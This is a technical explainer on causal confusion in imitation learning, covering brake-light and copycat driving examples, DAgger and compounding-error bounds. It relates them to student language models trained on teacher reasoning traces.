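# Causal confusion in language models trained to imitate reasoning traces

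## Imitating actions and imitating reasoning: the basic ideas

Causal confusion occurs when a system that learns by imitating an expert's recorded behavior relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's choices, and so makes mistakes when it acts for itself. The idea comes from research on controlling robots, vehicles and games, where *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving a learner more information could make it perform worse. Language models now often learn to reason by imitation too. A smaller model, the student, trains on worked solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher. The question is whether this training can cause the same failure.

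Suppose the teacher multiplies 17 by 23, gets 391, writes "Wait, let me check", works out 20 × 23 minus 3 × 23, and gets 391 again. The student trains on thousands of passages like this but learns only to write the words that go with checking. On a new problem, it makes a multiplication error, writes "Wait, let me check", and continues with "Yes, that's right" without doing any arithmetic in between.

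### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning. For example, a person drives for some hours while a recorder stores what the camera shows at each moment (the observation) together with how the driver steers or brakes (the action). Behavioural cloning then uses supervised learning to fit a policy, which is a rule that takes an observation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy's parameters until the policy's predictions match what the driver did.

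The loss is the size of the mismatch between the policy's action and the expert's. For a steering angle, it might be the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles. For a choice among a few discrete actions, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's choice. To check that the policy has not just memorised the recordings, engineers set some aside and measure the loss on these held-out demonstrations.

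However, held-out demonstrations also come from the expert, so every observation in them results from the expert's driving. Once the policy drives, its own actions produce the next observation, and a slightly late turn leaves the car somewhere the expert never took it.

### The same procedure on text

Trace distillation applies this method to a reasoning trace, the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes two stages. First, the teacher writes a trace and an answer for each question in a dataset, and the developers keep only the examples with correct answers. Then the student trains on those examples. Because the filter checks only the answer, it keeps traces that reach the correct answer despite a faulty step.

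Call the question x, and call the teacher's trace and answer together y, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂, and so on. The student minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's text so far. A token to which the student gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum; one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6.

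Training a language model to imitate reasoning traces is a form of behavioural cloning. The observation is the prefix, meaning the question plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) worked out this correspondence for language models in general. Appending a token to the text corresponds to the environment's response to an action, and the usual training loss equals the behavioural cloning loss up to a constant.

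The sum gives every token the same weight, which Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, call "uniform token-level imitation". *HEAL* (2026) splits the sum into a part for the trace and a part for the answer. With a trace of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 20, the answer supplies about one percent of the terms. Tokens still differ in influence, since one that the student already predicts well adds almost nothing to the sum. But nothing in the sum distinguishes a digit that matters from a turn of phrase that doesn't. In the multiplication example, the student can predict the second "391" without doing any arithmetic, by copying the number from the prefix.

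A student can lower this loss by using any feature of the prefix that helps predict the next token, whether or not the teacher's reasoning depended on it. Nothing in the loss forces the student to learn the causal structure of that reasoning, although Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that optimising it over long traces "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures" and keeps it from exploiting surface correlations. The student may well learn the right structure, but this has to be tested by experiment, and the same survey lists studies on both sides of whether such training teaches reasoning or mainly its form.

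Developers use trace distillation widely because copying a strong model's traces is a cheap way to get a small model that reasons. Small models can run on local hardware, which *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) counts among their advantages for privacy and security. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists the best-known family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was made by training existing models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 teacher-written samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning samples. It also lists Bespoke-Stratos, which used 17,000 samples. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), this kind of supervised training produces competitive small models without reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones. But imitation is often only the first stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026),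 a practical guide to reinforcement learning, finds that the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both start with imitation, to establish the form, and then use reinforcement learning. This later training means that a fault left by imitation may not survive into the finished model.

### Causes, correlates and held-out error

A feature of the observation is a cause of the expert's action if changing that feature alone would change the action. It is a correlate if it varies with the action in the recordings, for whatever reason. A nuisance feature is a correlate that does not influence the action, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

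We can distinguish a cause from a nuisance feature by intervening, which means setting a variable by hand, regardless of what would normally determine it, and observing what follows. For example, we could switch on the dashboard light and see whether the driver brakes. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) applies the same method to text. It overwrites the contents of a model's reasoning block, for instance by shuffling its tokens or cutting it short, then closes the block and forces the model to answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the wording of the trace did not determine it.

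Causal confusion is a mismatch between what the expert's action depends on and what the student's output depends on. Altering what the expert sees shows the first, and altering the text given to a trained student shows the second, so evidence about the student alone can't fully establish causal confusion.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a learner receives in training and those it receives in use. In imitation learning, the learner causes much of this shift because its own actions (or tokens) become part of its later inputs.

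A low held-out loss is weak evidence that a student model has learned to check its work. Suppose 100 held-out teacher traces each contain a check, and 95 of the checks confirm the earlier result while 5 overturn it. One student redoes the calculation and reports what it finds. Another writes "Yes, that's right" every time. The second student still predicts the outcome correctly in 95 cases, and its modest loss on the other five barely changes the average over thousands of other tokens. Now suppose both students solve 100 problems on their own, and each gets the initial result wrong on 40. The first student may catch some of those errors, but the second will confirm all 40.

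The 95 is invented, but real traces look much like this. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight reasoning models, working on five sets of mathematics problems, continued to reason after reaching a candidate answer. Over 90 percent of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to label individual steps and found that 85 to 95 percent of rechecks confirmed earlier work. These checks may still be genuine, since an honest check of a correct result also confirms it, but the data contain few cases in which checking and pretending to check lead to different next words.

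If a cause and a nuisance feature always agree in the expert's recordings, a policy that uses either one gets the same loss, no matter how much held-out data of the same kind is added. Only examples in which the two disagree can show which one the policy uses, and the expert may seldom produce any. This problem arises naturally in sequential tasks because, as de Haan and colleagues explain, the previous observation and action influence every feature of the present observation, so features that the expert ignores still carry information about what the expert will do next. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can predict the expert's response to interventions only if it uses the right causes.

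### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that a student "only imitates" reasoning may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

They may mean that the student reproduces the look of a trace without the steps that made it useful. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training cybersecurity models, describes small students that copied a teacher's terse style "without acquiring the underlying computation", apparently because the terse traces skipped inferences that the students could not fill in. That account rests on a reading of individual cases. In a controlled comparison, Kang and colleagues cut teacher traces off after the first, second and up to the sixth candidate answer, matched the resulting datasets at 28 million tokens each, and trained two models on them. Training on traces with six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by about 4 points on average.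 Most of that gain came from better first answers, which added 3.75 points, while later corrections added only 0.3.

Kang and colleagues found that checks mostly confirm the earlier answer in models trained by reinforcement learning, as they do in distilled models. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checks made after an answer mostly repeat the earlier reasoning. A student whose checks have no effect may therefore be copying its teacher faithfully, because the teacher's own checks may do very little. To show that the student copied only the form of a step, one has to show that the step contributed to the teacher's answer. There is also some evidence that students' reflection is useful. In *EDGE-GRPO* (2025), two students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reflected more often than the other models tested, and their reflection was associated with higher accuracy. But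 the paper identified reflection by phrases such as "check again", and this correlation can't show that reflecting caused the higher accuracy.

Another criticism is that the student's answer does not depend on its trace, because the student has learned a shortcut from question to answer. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) tries to prevent this by training the student on the trace and on the answer in separate steps. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) also has the student practise correcting faulty traces. A student can use a shortcut even when its trace contains no errors, and a student that copies the form of reasoning can still depend completely on its trace. For example, the student that wrote "Yes, that's right" may give the wrong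 answer because it wrote that.

The remaining claim, about drift, is that the student does well while it continues the teacher's text and fails once its own text departs from it. Language researchers call the mismatch between training on the teacher's text and continuing one's own exposure bias. Arora and colleagues borrow a bound from imitation learning, in which a student with an average error per token of ε on the teacher's text has a total excess error between Tε and T²ε over a text of T tokens that it writes itself. For 1,000 tokens and an ε of 0.001, the total is between 1 and 1,000. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found that the growth was close to quadratic. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it accumulated about 61 percent more error than it would have with no compounding. Perplexity, the standard score for language models, reflects only the average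 error per token and does not measure this compounding.

It is less clear how much of that carries over to today's students. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that errors probably compound because of imperfect fitting, not because of next-token prediction itself. But a small student may be unable to fit its teacher exactly. For that case, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that compounding is avoidable in principle, but that efficient algorithms can reduce it only to a limited extent.

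Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, solve a simple case mathematically. Their teacher trace is a few steps of gradient descent, which improves a solution step by step, on a regression problem. The student learns to predict each step from the teacher's previous one, and must then continue from its own previous steps. The student either reproduces the method well past the length it trained on, settles at a bounded error, or diverges, with squared error growing quadratically or exponentially. Which of these happens depends on how many examples each problem contains and how much trace data there is. When each problem has few examples, adding trace data can make long runs worse before it makes them better.

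Something like drift also occurs in practice. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that plain supervised training left a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model brittle and repetitive, with some outputs that never ended. Training it to match a teacher's token probabilities reduced the verbosity. Such drift can occur without causal confusion, since a student that relies on all the right features but computes them slightly wrongly will also drift. Causal confusion is one reason the drift might be abrupt.

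### Readers of traces

All this matters more because many people read the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. In the user study for *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that turns traces into interactive diagrams, one participant said that trust "comes from understanding how it got this result".

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how reading a model's reasoning trace affects people's trust in its answers. They showed high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of them wrong, and asked which answers were correct. People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3 percent of them, while people who also saw the reasoning traces accepted 64.5 percent. The researchers conclude that traces persuade without informing. Their results are slightly more favorable to traces than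 that, because the extra acceptance went almost entirely to correct answers. But readers accepted about 54 percent of the wrong answers with or without the trace, so there is no sign that reading it helped them catch mistakes. These numbers are rough, since each group had only 25 people.

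## How imitation learners in control come to rely on the wrong features

De Haan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives camera images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both networks reach a low training loss, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake only when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

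Testing on held-out recordings doesn't expose the fault. Suppose there are 10,000 held-out frames, and in 95 percent of them the driver's action, braking or not braking, is the same as in the frame before. The light in each frame reflects the previous frame's action, so a policy that brakes exactly when the light is on agrees with the driver in 9,500 frames. It is wrong in all 500 frames where the driver starts or stops braking. A policy that bases its braking on the road but is wrong in 6 percent of frames would score 94 percent, so an engineer comparing the two on held-out data would choose the one that copies the light.

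When the engineer then puts that policy in a car, the brake light is off, so the policy doesn't brake and the light stays off. Despite its 95 percent score, the policy never begins to brake, even when a pedestrian steps into the road.

### What the driver would do if someone else set the light

De Haan and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The expert's present action is A, and the present observation is X. X has many components, such as the light and the pedestrian's position, but only those the expert responds to have arrows to A. The previous observation and action, together called Z, have arrows to every component of X. Because of this shared history, the light predicts braking, although no arrow connects the two. De Haan and colleagues call Z a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two things vary together.

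Once the policy drives, its own actions enter Z, and the light then shows only what the policy just did, right or wrong.

Suppose the driver in the example brakes in 2,500 of 10,000 frames. The light is on in 2,500 frames, and the driver is still braking in 2,250 of them, so the probability of braking given that the light is on is 90 percent. In the 7,500 frames with the light off, it is about 3 percent. If someone rewired the light and switched it on and off at random, the driver would brake about 25 percent of the time whether the light was on or off. In causal notation, the first kind of probability is written p(A | X) and the second p(A | do(X)), where do(X) means that someone has set X by hand.

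De Haan and colleagues argue that a robust policy needs p(A | do(X)), where X now stands for the whole observation. Distribution shift changes which observations occur, which is equivalent to setting X to new values. A policy that matches the expert for every possible setting of X will therefore also match it on the observations that the policy's own driving produces.

In their proof that such a policy must use the right causes, setting X by hand cuts the arrows from Z into X, so the light no longer carries information about the past. The action can then depend only on components with an arrow to it, and two models that agree about every intervention must have the same arrows. The proof assumes that no influences cancel exactly.

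De Haan and colleagues found that a statistical measure computed from the recordings alone did not separate the causes of the expert's actions from a nuisance feature. They used MountainCar, a simple task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and added the expert's previous action to the input as the nuisance feature. They then measured how much information each input carried about the expert's next action. The two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the nuisance feature carried 0.65.

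Standard causal discovery algorithms test whether an input still adds information once Z is known. In MountainCar, each of the three inputs added less than 0.03 bits, so such an algorithm would identify none of them as a cause of the expert's actions. This happens because the simulator computes the car's present state exactly from the previous state and action, so X adds no information once Z is known.

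### Adding the previous action to the input

To measure how much this affects performance, de Haan and colleagues trained policies with the expert's previous action added to the input in five standard tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The previous action was an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper, and a symbol on the screen in the games. For comparison, they trained policies with the same architecture and demonstrations, but replaced the number with random noise and left the symbol off the screen.

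All the policies reached almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When run in the environment, the comparison policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies that received the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action had both lower held-out loss and lower reward, so a developer choosing by held-out loss would have picked the worse policy.

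The researchers added these nuisance features themselves, so the tests show that the confusion can happen but not how often it does. For a more natural case, they turned to *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), which trained policies on 2.5 million frames of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies received the camera image and a computed overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In one version, the overhead view also showed the car's recent path.

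| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The first row is the usual negative-logarithm loss, although it is labelled perplexity in the original table. If the logarithms are natural, the policy with history typically gave the expert's choice among nine actions a probability of about 43 percent, compared with about 37 percent for the policy without history. An intervention means the game's own driver took over because the car had got stuck.

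The same reversal appeared when the overhead view kept north at the top instead of turning with the car. There, history lowered the held-out loss from 0.969 to 0.853 but raised collisions from 2.46 to 6.60. De Haan and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence that causal confusion is widespread in realistic settings. The symptom is certainly there, but the collision counts vary a great deal (the 6.49 has a standard deviation of 5.72), and the comparison doesn't test whether altering the drawn path changes the steering. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the result to overfitting to the expert's data distribution.

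### Copycats and stalled cars

A single camera frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so developers often give a driving policy several recent frames. But two frames also show how the expert's own car has just moved, which lets the policy infer the expert's last action. If the expert seldom changes action, the policy can easily achieve a low loss by repeating the last one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, and argue that it explains many reported cases of causal confusion.

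Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action predicts every frame correctly except the one in which the driver pulls away, but if it controlled the car, it would wait at the light forever.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying of previous actions in six simulated robots. The policies saw only the robot's joint positions at the current and previous steps. They then trained a separate small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a policy copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and in all six tasks they were. In Hopper the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the policy, and in Humanoid it was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the policy. The policies tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward in the tasks where their actions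 had become most predictable. One two-legged robot fell over because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some policies for HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

Even so, the policy that saw two steps earned more reward than the policy that saw one in five of the six tasks, though in Hopper the gain was within the noise. In Ant, which uses a four-legged robot, it earned 1,750 against 1,300. A policy can evidently copy its last action and still benefit from seeing the past, so checking whether extra information lowers performance won't catch every case of copying. Held-out loss is no better a guide. When Wen and colleagues trained a Hopper policy to discard leftover information about the previous action, its held-out error rose about tenfold, but its reward more than doubled.

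A related fault appears in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), a large study in the driving simulator CARLA. The policies received one camera image and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stationary car, say at a red light, nearly always stays still in the next moment. The policies learn to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stop too often and have trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

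A driving policy needs speed as an input to determine whether to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. The mistake is using low speed to decide whether it is time to go.

The researchers counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before its time ran out. Among policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, those trained on more data failed this way more often. The most striking result came from drives through an unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather, with no other cars or pedestrians. The policy trained on 10 hours completed 90.67 percent of these drives and ran out of time in 4 percent, while the policy trained on 100 hours completed 55.33 percent and ran out of time in 42 percent.

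The extra data had much less effect in other conditions. In the same empty town in familiar weather, it cut time-outs from 12.67 to 7.67 percent, and in the training town it made little difference. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the harm to a lack of variety in the added hours, most of which repeat a few simple behaviors.

### Feedback without a hidden cause

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that imitation learners come to rely on previous actions, but they reject the causal explanation. An unobserved confounder distorts what a learner can infer, but they point out that in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the policy observes everything that influenced the expert.

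In the brake light example, the driver brakes in 90 percent of the frames where the light is on. But if the driver responds only to the road, the driver never brakes when the road is clear, whether the light is on or off. A policy that uses the whole image can therefore learn the right rule from the recordings. Reading the road perfectly would score 100 percent, compared with 95 percent for copying the light. Once X includes everything the expert responds to, p(A | X) and p(A | do(X)) are the same.

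This argument holds only if the recordings are plentiful and include enough frames in which the light does not match what is on the road, and if the policy can represent the expert's rule.

In practice, according to Spencer and colleagues, one of these conditions fails and the policy retains some error. The error is concentrated in particular situations because the policy relies on features that predict the expert's actions well but that its own actions alter. For example, if the policy brakes by mistake, its next input shows that the car was braking, so it brakes again, and the car's behavior moves further from anything the expert did. Spencer and colleagues call this feedback-driven covariate shift, meaning a distribution shift that the learner itself causes.

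Whether more data helps then depends on the task. In what they call the easy regime, the policy can represent the expert's rule exactly, so enough data reduces the error to zero and ordinary behavioural cloning works.

If the policy can't represent the rule, some average error ε per step remains however many demonstrations there are. How many mistakes this leads to depends on how well the expert's recordings cover the situations the policy gets into. If the policy visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert did, the expected number of disagreements with the expert over T steps is at most TCε. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and C = 20, this limit is 2. Spencer and colleagues call this case the Goldilocks regime and suspect that it is common in real applications. More data can't remove the remaining error in this regime, but they show that a simulator can stop it from compounding.

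In the hard regime, the policy reaches situations that the expert never visits. C is then infinite, and the only guarantee left is T²ε, which is 10 disagreements in the same example. More recordings of the same expert don't help, because they won't include those situations either.

The paper's experiments partly support this account. With 25 demonstrations per task, ordinary cloning came close to the expert on most of the standard control tasks. In Hopper, it averaged 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. Adding the previous action to the input made almost no difference in MountainCar (−105 with it and −108 without), although de Haan and colleagues had found that it did harm there. Spencer and colleagues also report that when they repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, they got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different kinds of model.

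When the policy could see its previous action, its average reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451 in Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and from 3,353 to 2,919 in Ant. The results vary so widely that these drops may be due to chance, but de Haan and colleagues would predict a drop in both cases.

Spencer and colleagues seem to be right on the narrow question of confounding. The graph that de Haan and colleagues draw contains no unobserved cause, and some of their policies did catch up when they had more demonstrations. The phenomenon is still real, since both accounts describe a learner that relies on a feature the expert ignores. They disagree about why it does so and what would stop it.

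### Causes missing from the recordings

Spencer and colleagues grant that cloning would do badly even with unlimited data if a cause were unobserved. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies that case. Suppose a drone pilot is trying to fly straight in a persistent wind. The recordings contain the drone's position and its actual heading, but not the wind. A gust pushes the drone left and, because it is still blowing, also pushes the next recorded heading left. Being on the left is therefore correlated with turning further left in the recordings, and a policy that copies this pattern swerves more than the pilot did.

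In their equations, the recorded action at time t is

$$a_t = \pi(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1},$$

where π(sₜ) is what the pilot intends to do in state sₜ, and each u is an independent gust that lasts for two steps. The gust uₜ₋₁ also disturbed the previous action and, through it, the present state. It is therefore present in both the input and the output that cloning tries to relate.

In a small invented example, the state s is the drone's distance from the intended line, each action adds to that distance, and the pilot always aims straight back to the line, so π(s) = −s. The distance at any moment is then the sum of the last two gusts, uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂. On average, half of it comes from uₜ₋₁, which is still blowing, so the average recorded action is −s + s/2, or −s/2, and cloning learns to correct only half of each deviation. In the same wind, the cloned policy's distance from the line has twice the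 variance of the pilot's. More recordings don't help, because they only make the estimate of the wrong rule more precise.

Experimental results are consistent with the theory. Swamy and colleagues added noise of this kind to the actions of simulated experts. In HalfCheetah and Ant, cloning did significantly worse than methods that use earlier states to filter out the noise, and with enough data those methods nearly matched the expert. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, notes that these methods rely on the fairly strong assumption that the noise simply adds to the intended action.

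Lasting noise, which Swamy and colleagues offer as a plausible explanation for the repeated actions that others had observed, probably doesn't explain the cases above. Swamy and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues that de Haan and colleagues' examples contain no hidden cause. Codevilla and colleagues deliberately disturbed their expert's steering, but they kept the disturbance out of the training data, and the inertia problem concerns the throttle rather than the steering.

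The missing cause can also be something that the expert saw and the learner didn't. In *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (2022), Swamy gives the example of a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. Giving the policy a history is useful because it could still infer the sign from other cars slowing down. But in the recordings, the expert's last action is also evidence of the sign, because a driver who has just begun to brake probably saw something. When the policy drives, the last action in its history is its own, and it treats that action as though the expert had chosen it. Early in a drive, the policy has little information and is bound to make mistakes, and it then bases later actions on them. For example, a car that has begun to turn may keep turning until it is driving in circles.

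More demonstrations may not fix this, because they show what the expert does after the expert's own actions rather than after the policy's. In experiments that Swamy describes, access to history could hurt a policy that had learned only from expert data, but didn't hurt one that had also practised in the environment. A language model that continues its own reasoning trace is in a similar position. A developer can hide a dashboard from a driving policy, but hiding the whole trace from a language model would also remove the reasoning in it.

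Practice may not fully protect a learner from relying on the wrong features. De Haan and colleagues found that adversarial imitation, which compares the learner's own attempts with the expert's, did about equally well with and without the previous action as an input. But Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, found that the same method's score in Hopper fell from 3,506 to 579. They deliberately made the test conditions different from the training conditions, which may explain the disagreement.

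The stalled cars in CARLA are still hard to explain. Lasting noise would make cloning settle on a wrong rule as data accumulates, and a policy that can't represent the expert's rule should level off at some error. Neither account directly predicts that a policy trained on ten times the data will complete far fewer drives. Limited capacity may be part of the answer. When Codevilla and colleagues trained a smaller network on their more complex dataset, it fitted only the stretches where the demonstrator is stopped at traffic lights. If a larger network has the same problem to a lesser degree, adding many hours of routine driving could lower its average loss while making it worse at the few moments when a stationary car has to move.

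## How DAgger and targeted queries correct the error in control

In the brake light example, the recordings contain no frames in which the driver deals with the policy's mistakes, because the driver never makes them. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a way of collecting those frames. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed it as a loop around ordinary behavioural cloning:

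1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the developer records the states it reaches.
3. For each of those states, the expert gives the action that the expert would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

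In step 3 the expert only labels the states that the car reached while the learner was steering. In an optional variant, the expert steers for some of the time steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A human steered, and a linear controller learned to steer from images of 25 by 19 pixels. With ordinary cloning, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps the human recorded, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

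Another experiment used Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumps well before it reaches one, so its recordings don't show what to do when standing right next to an obstacle. Under DAgger, Mario got stuck in the early rounds, the planner labelled those frames, and later policies learned to get free. Those later policies covered about 3,000 units of a stage that averages a little over 4,200.

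### Why errors compound, and when DAgger prevents it

Suppose a cloned policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε at each step in states that the expert visits. Over T steps, the probability that it makes at least one mistake is at most Tε. In the worst case, one mistake takes it to a state that the expert doesn't visit, and it gets every remaining step wrong. It can make at most T mistakes in total, so the expected number of mistakes is at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

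Some tasks are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Their formula fits a learner that should keep repeating the same digit, 0 or 1, but accidentally switches with probability ε at each step. After a switch, it repeats the wrong digit until another accident switches it back. If ε is 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 wrong digits in a sequence of 100 and 17.7 in a sequence of 200. If someone corrected the previous digit before each prediction, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2.

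The better bound for DAgger depends on ε′, the policy's error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and on u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

To see how they combine, we can compare runs in which the learner takes the first steps and the expert takes the rest. The learner's share starts at zero and grows by one step at a time until it covers the whole run. Each extension adds cost only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's, and then it adds at most u. There are T extensions, so the total extra cost is at most uTε′.

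DAgger's guarantee is useful only where the expert could have recovered from the mistake. For example, let T be 100 and both error rates 0.001. If the expert could undo any mistake with a penalty of 3, u is 3 and the limit is 0.3, compared with 10 for cloning. But if one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u is about 100 and the limit is 10 again.

We still need to show that DAgger finds a policy with a low ε′. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a game in which each new policy is scored on the states it visits. Each policy is the best fit to all the data from earlier rounds. For suitable losses, this strategy has "no regret", meaning its average score approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. At least one policy in the series must do as well as the average, and DAgger looks for it in step 5.

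The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited driving in each round. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the result is only a guide for them.

The two error rates also needn't be equal. DAgger's dataset includes all the odd situations early policies got into, and a small model may fit this mixture much worse than it fits the expert's recordings alone. If no single policy does well on the mixture, DAgger can have no regret relative to the best one and still do poorly. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) cites a proof by Cheng and Boots that DAgger can fail to settle on a policy with low loss even though the guarantee holds.

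### How much cloning loses on long tasks

The T²ε bound is the usual justification for using an interactive expert. Foster, Block and Misra argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the bound exaggerates the weakness of cloning, at least when the learner can copy the expert exactly.

Error can be measured over whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree during a run is therefore the same whichever of them chooses the actions, so recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. A run of T steps can go wrong in at most T of them, so the learner's expected number of extra mistakes is at most T times this probability.

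The usual negative-logarithm loss, summed over a run, measures how probable the policy makes the run as a whole. If the developer has n recorded runs and a set Π of candidate policies, minimising this loss brings the probability of a disagreement down to roughly log|Π|/n, with no factor of T. The extra cost is then of the order of

$$\frac{T \log|\Pi|}{n}, \quad \text{compared with} \quad \frac{T^2 \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

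in the older analysis. For a task twice as long, the developer needs twice as many recordings instead of four times as many. The corresponding figure for DAgger is uT log|Π|/n, which is no improvement unless u is well below 1.

This result holds only if the set of candidates includes the expert's own rule, the policy uses the same parameters at every step (as the networks that generate text do), and the expert does not act at random. If the expert does act at random, the number of recordings needed can grow with T², and interactive methods can't avoid this growth.

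The experimental results mostly fit this. Foster and colleagues gave each learner the same architecture as its expert so that it could represent the expert's rule. In Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, longer runs did not increase the learner's shortfall. In a text task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

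If the learner can't represent the expert's rule, the error grows with length again. One algorithm avoids this in theory, but *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* describes it as impractical because it has to optimise over a product of ratios, one for each step. Foster and colleagues' view is therefore close to that of Spencer and colleagues.

A policy that copies the brake light is right in most frames, but it makes at least one mistake in every drive where the driver starts to brake, which is nearly all of them. Enough recorded drives will therefore rule this policy out if the right rule is among the candidates.

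### What the learner's mistakes do to the correlation

DAgger can rule out the copying policy much sooner. In the original 10,000 frames, the policy that copies the light was right 95 percent of the time, and a policy that reads the road with some errors was right 94 percent. The copying policy then drives for another 10,000 frames. It never brakes, so the light never comes on. If the driver labels these frames afterwards and marks 2,500 of them as braking, the copying policy is wrong in all 2,500, and its score on the combined 20,000 frames falls to 85 percent. If the policy that reads the road still scores 94 percent, training now favors it.

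The light is still a useful predictor, because the driver still brakes 90 percent of the time when it is on. But when it is off, the driver now brakes in about 16 percent of frames instead of 3, so a policy that ignores the road makes more errors.

In the new frames, the policy's actions determined the light, while the driver's answers depended only on the road. DAgger had therefore intervened on the light, although no one planned the intervention. The frames show what the driver does when something other than the driver's own past behavior sets the light, which is what p(A | do(X)) describes.

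But nobody plans the learner's mistakes, so DAgger only breaks the correlations they happen to disturb. If a parked van stood near the crossing in every recording, it will still be there when the policy drives badly, and the policy can keep using it as a signal to brake.

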